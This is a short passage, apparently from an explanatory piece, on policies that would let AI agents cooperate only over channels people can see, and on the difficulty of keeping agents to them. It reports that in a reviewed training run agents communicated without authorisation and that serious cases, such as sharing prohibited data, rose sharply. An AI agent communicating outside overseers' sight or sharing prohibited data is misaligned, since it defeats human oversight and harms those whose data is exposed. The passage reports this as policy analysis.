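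Dai's warning applies less to a rule that lets AIs cooperate only where people can see them. Such a rule would preserve most of the commercial benefit, since a company gains little from messages between its agents that it can't read. The difficulty is making agents keep to the permitted channels. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the unreleased model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing prohibited data, had risen sharply.
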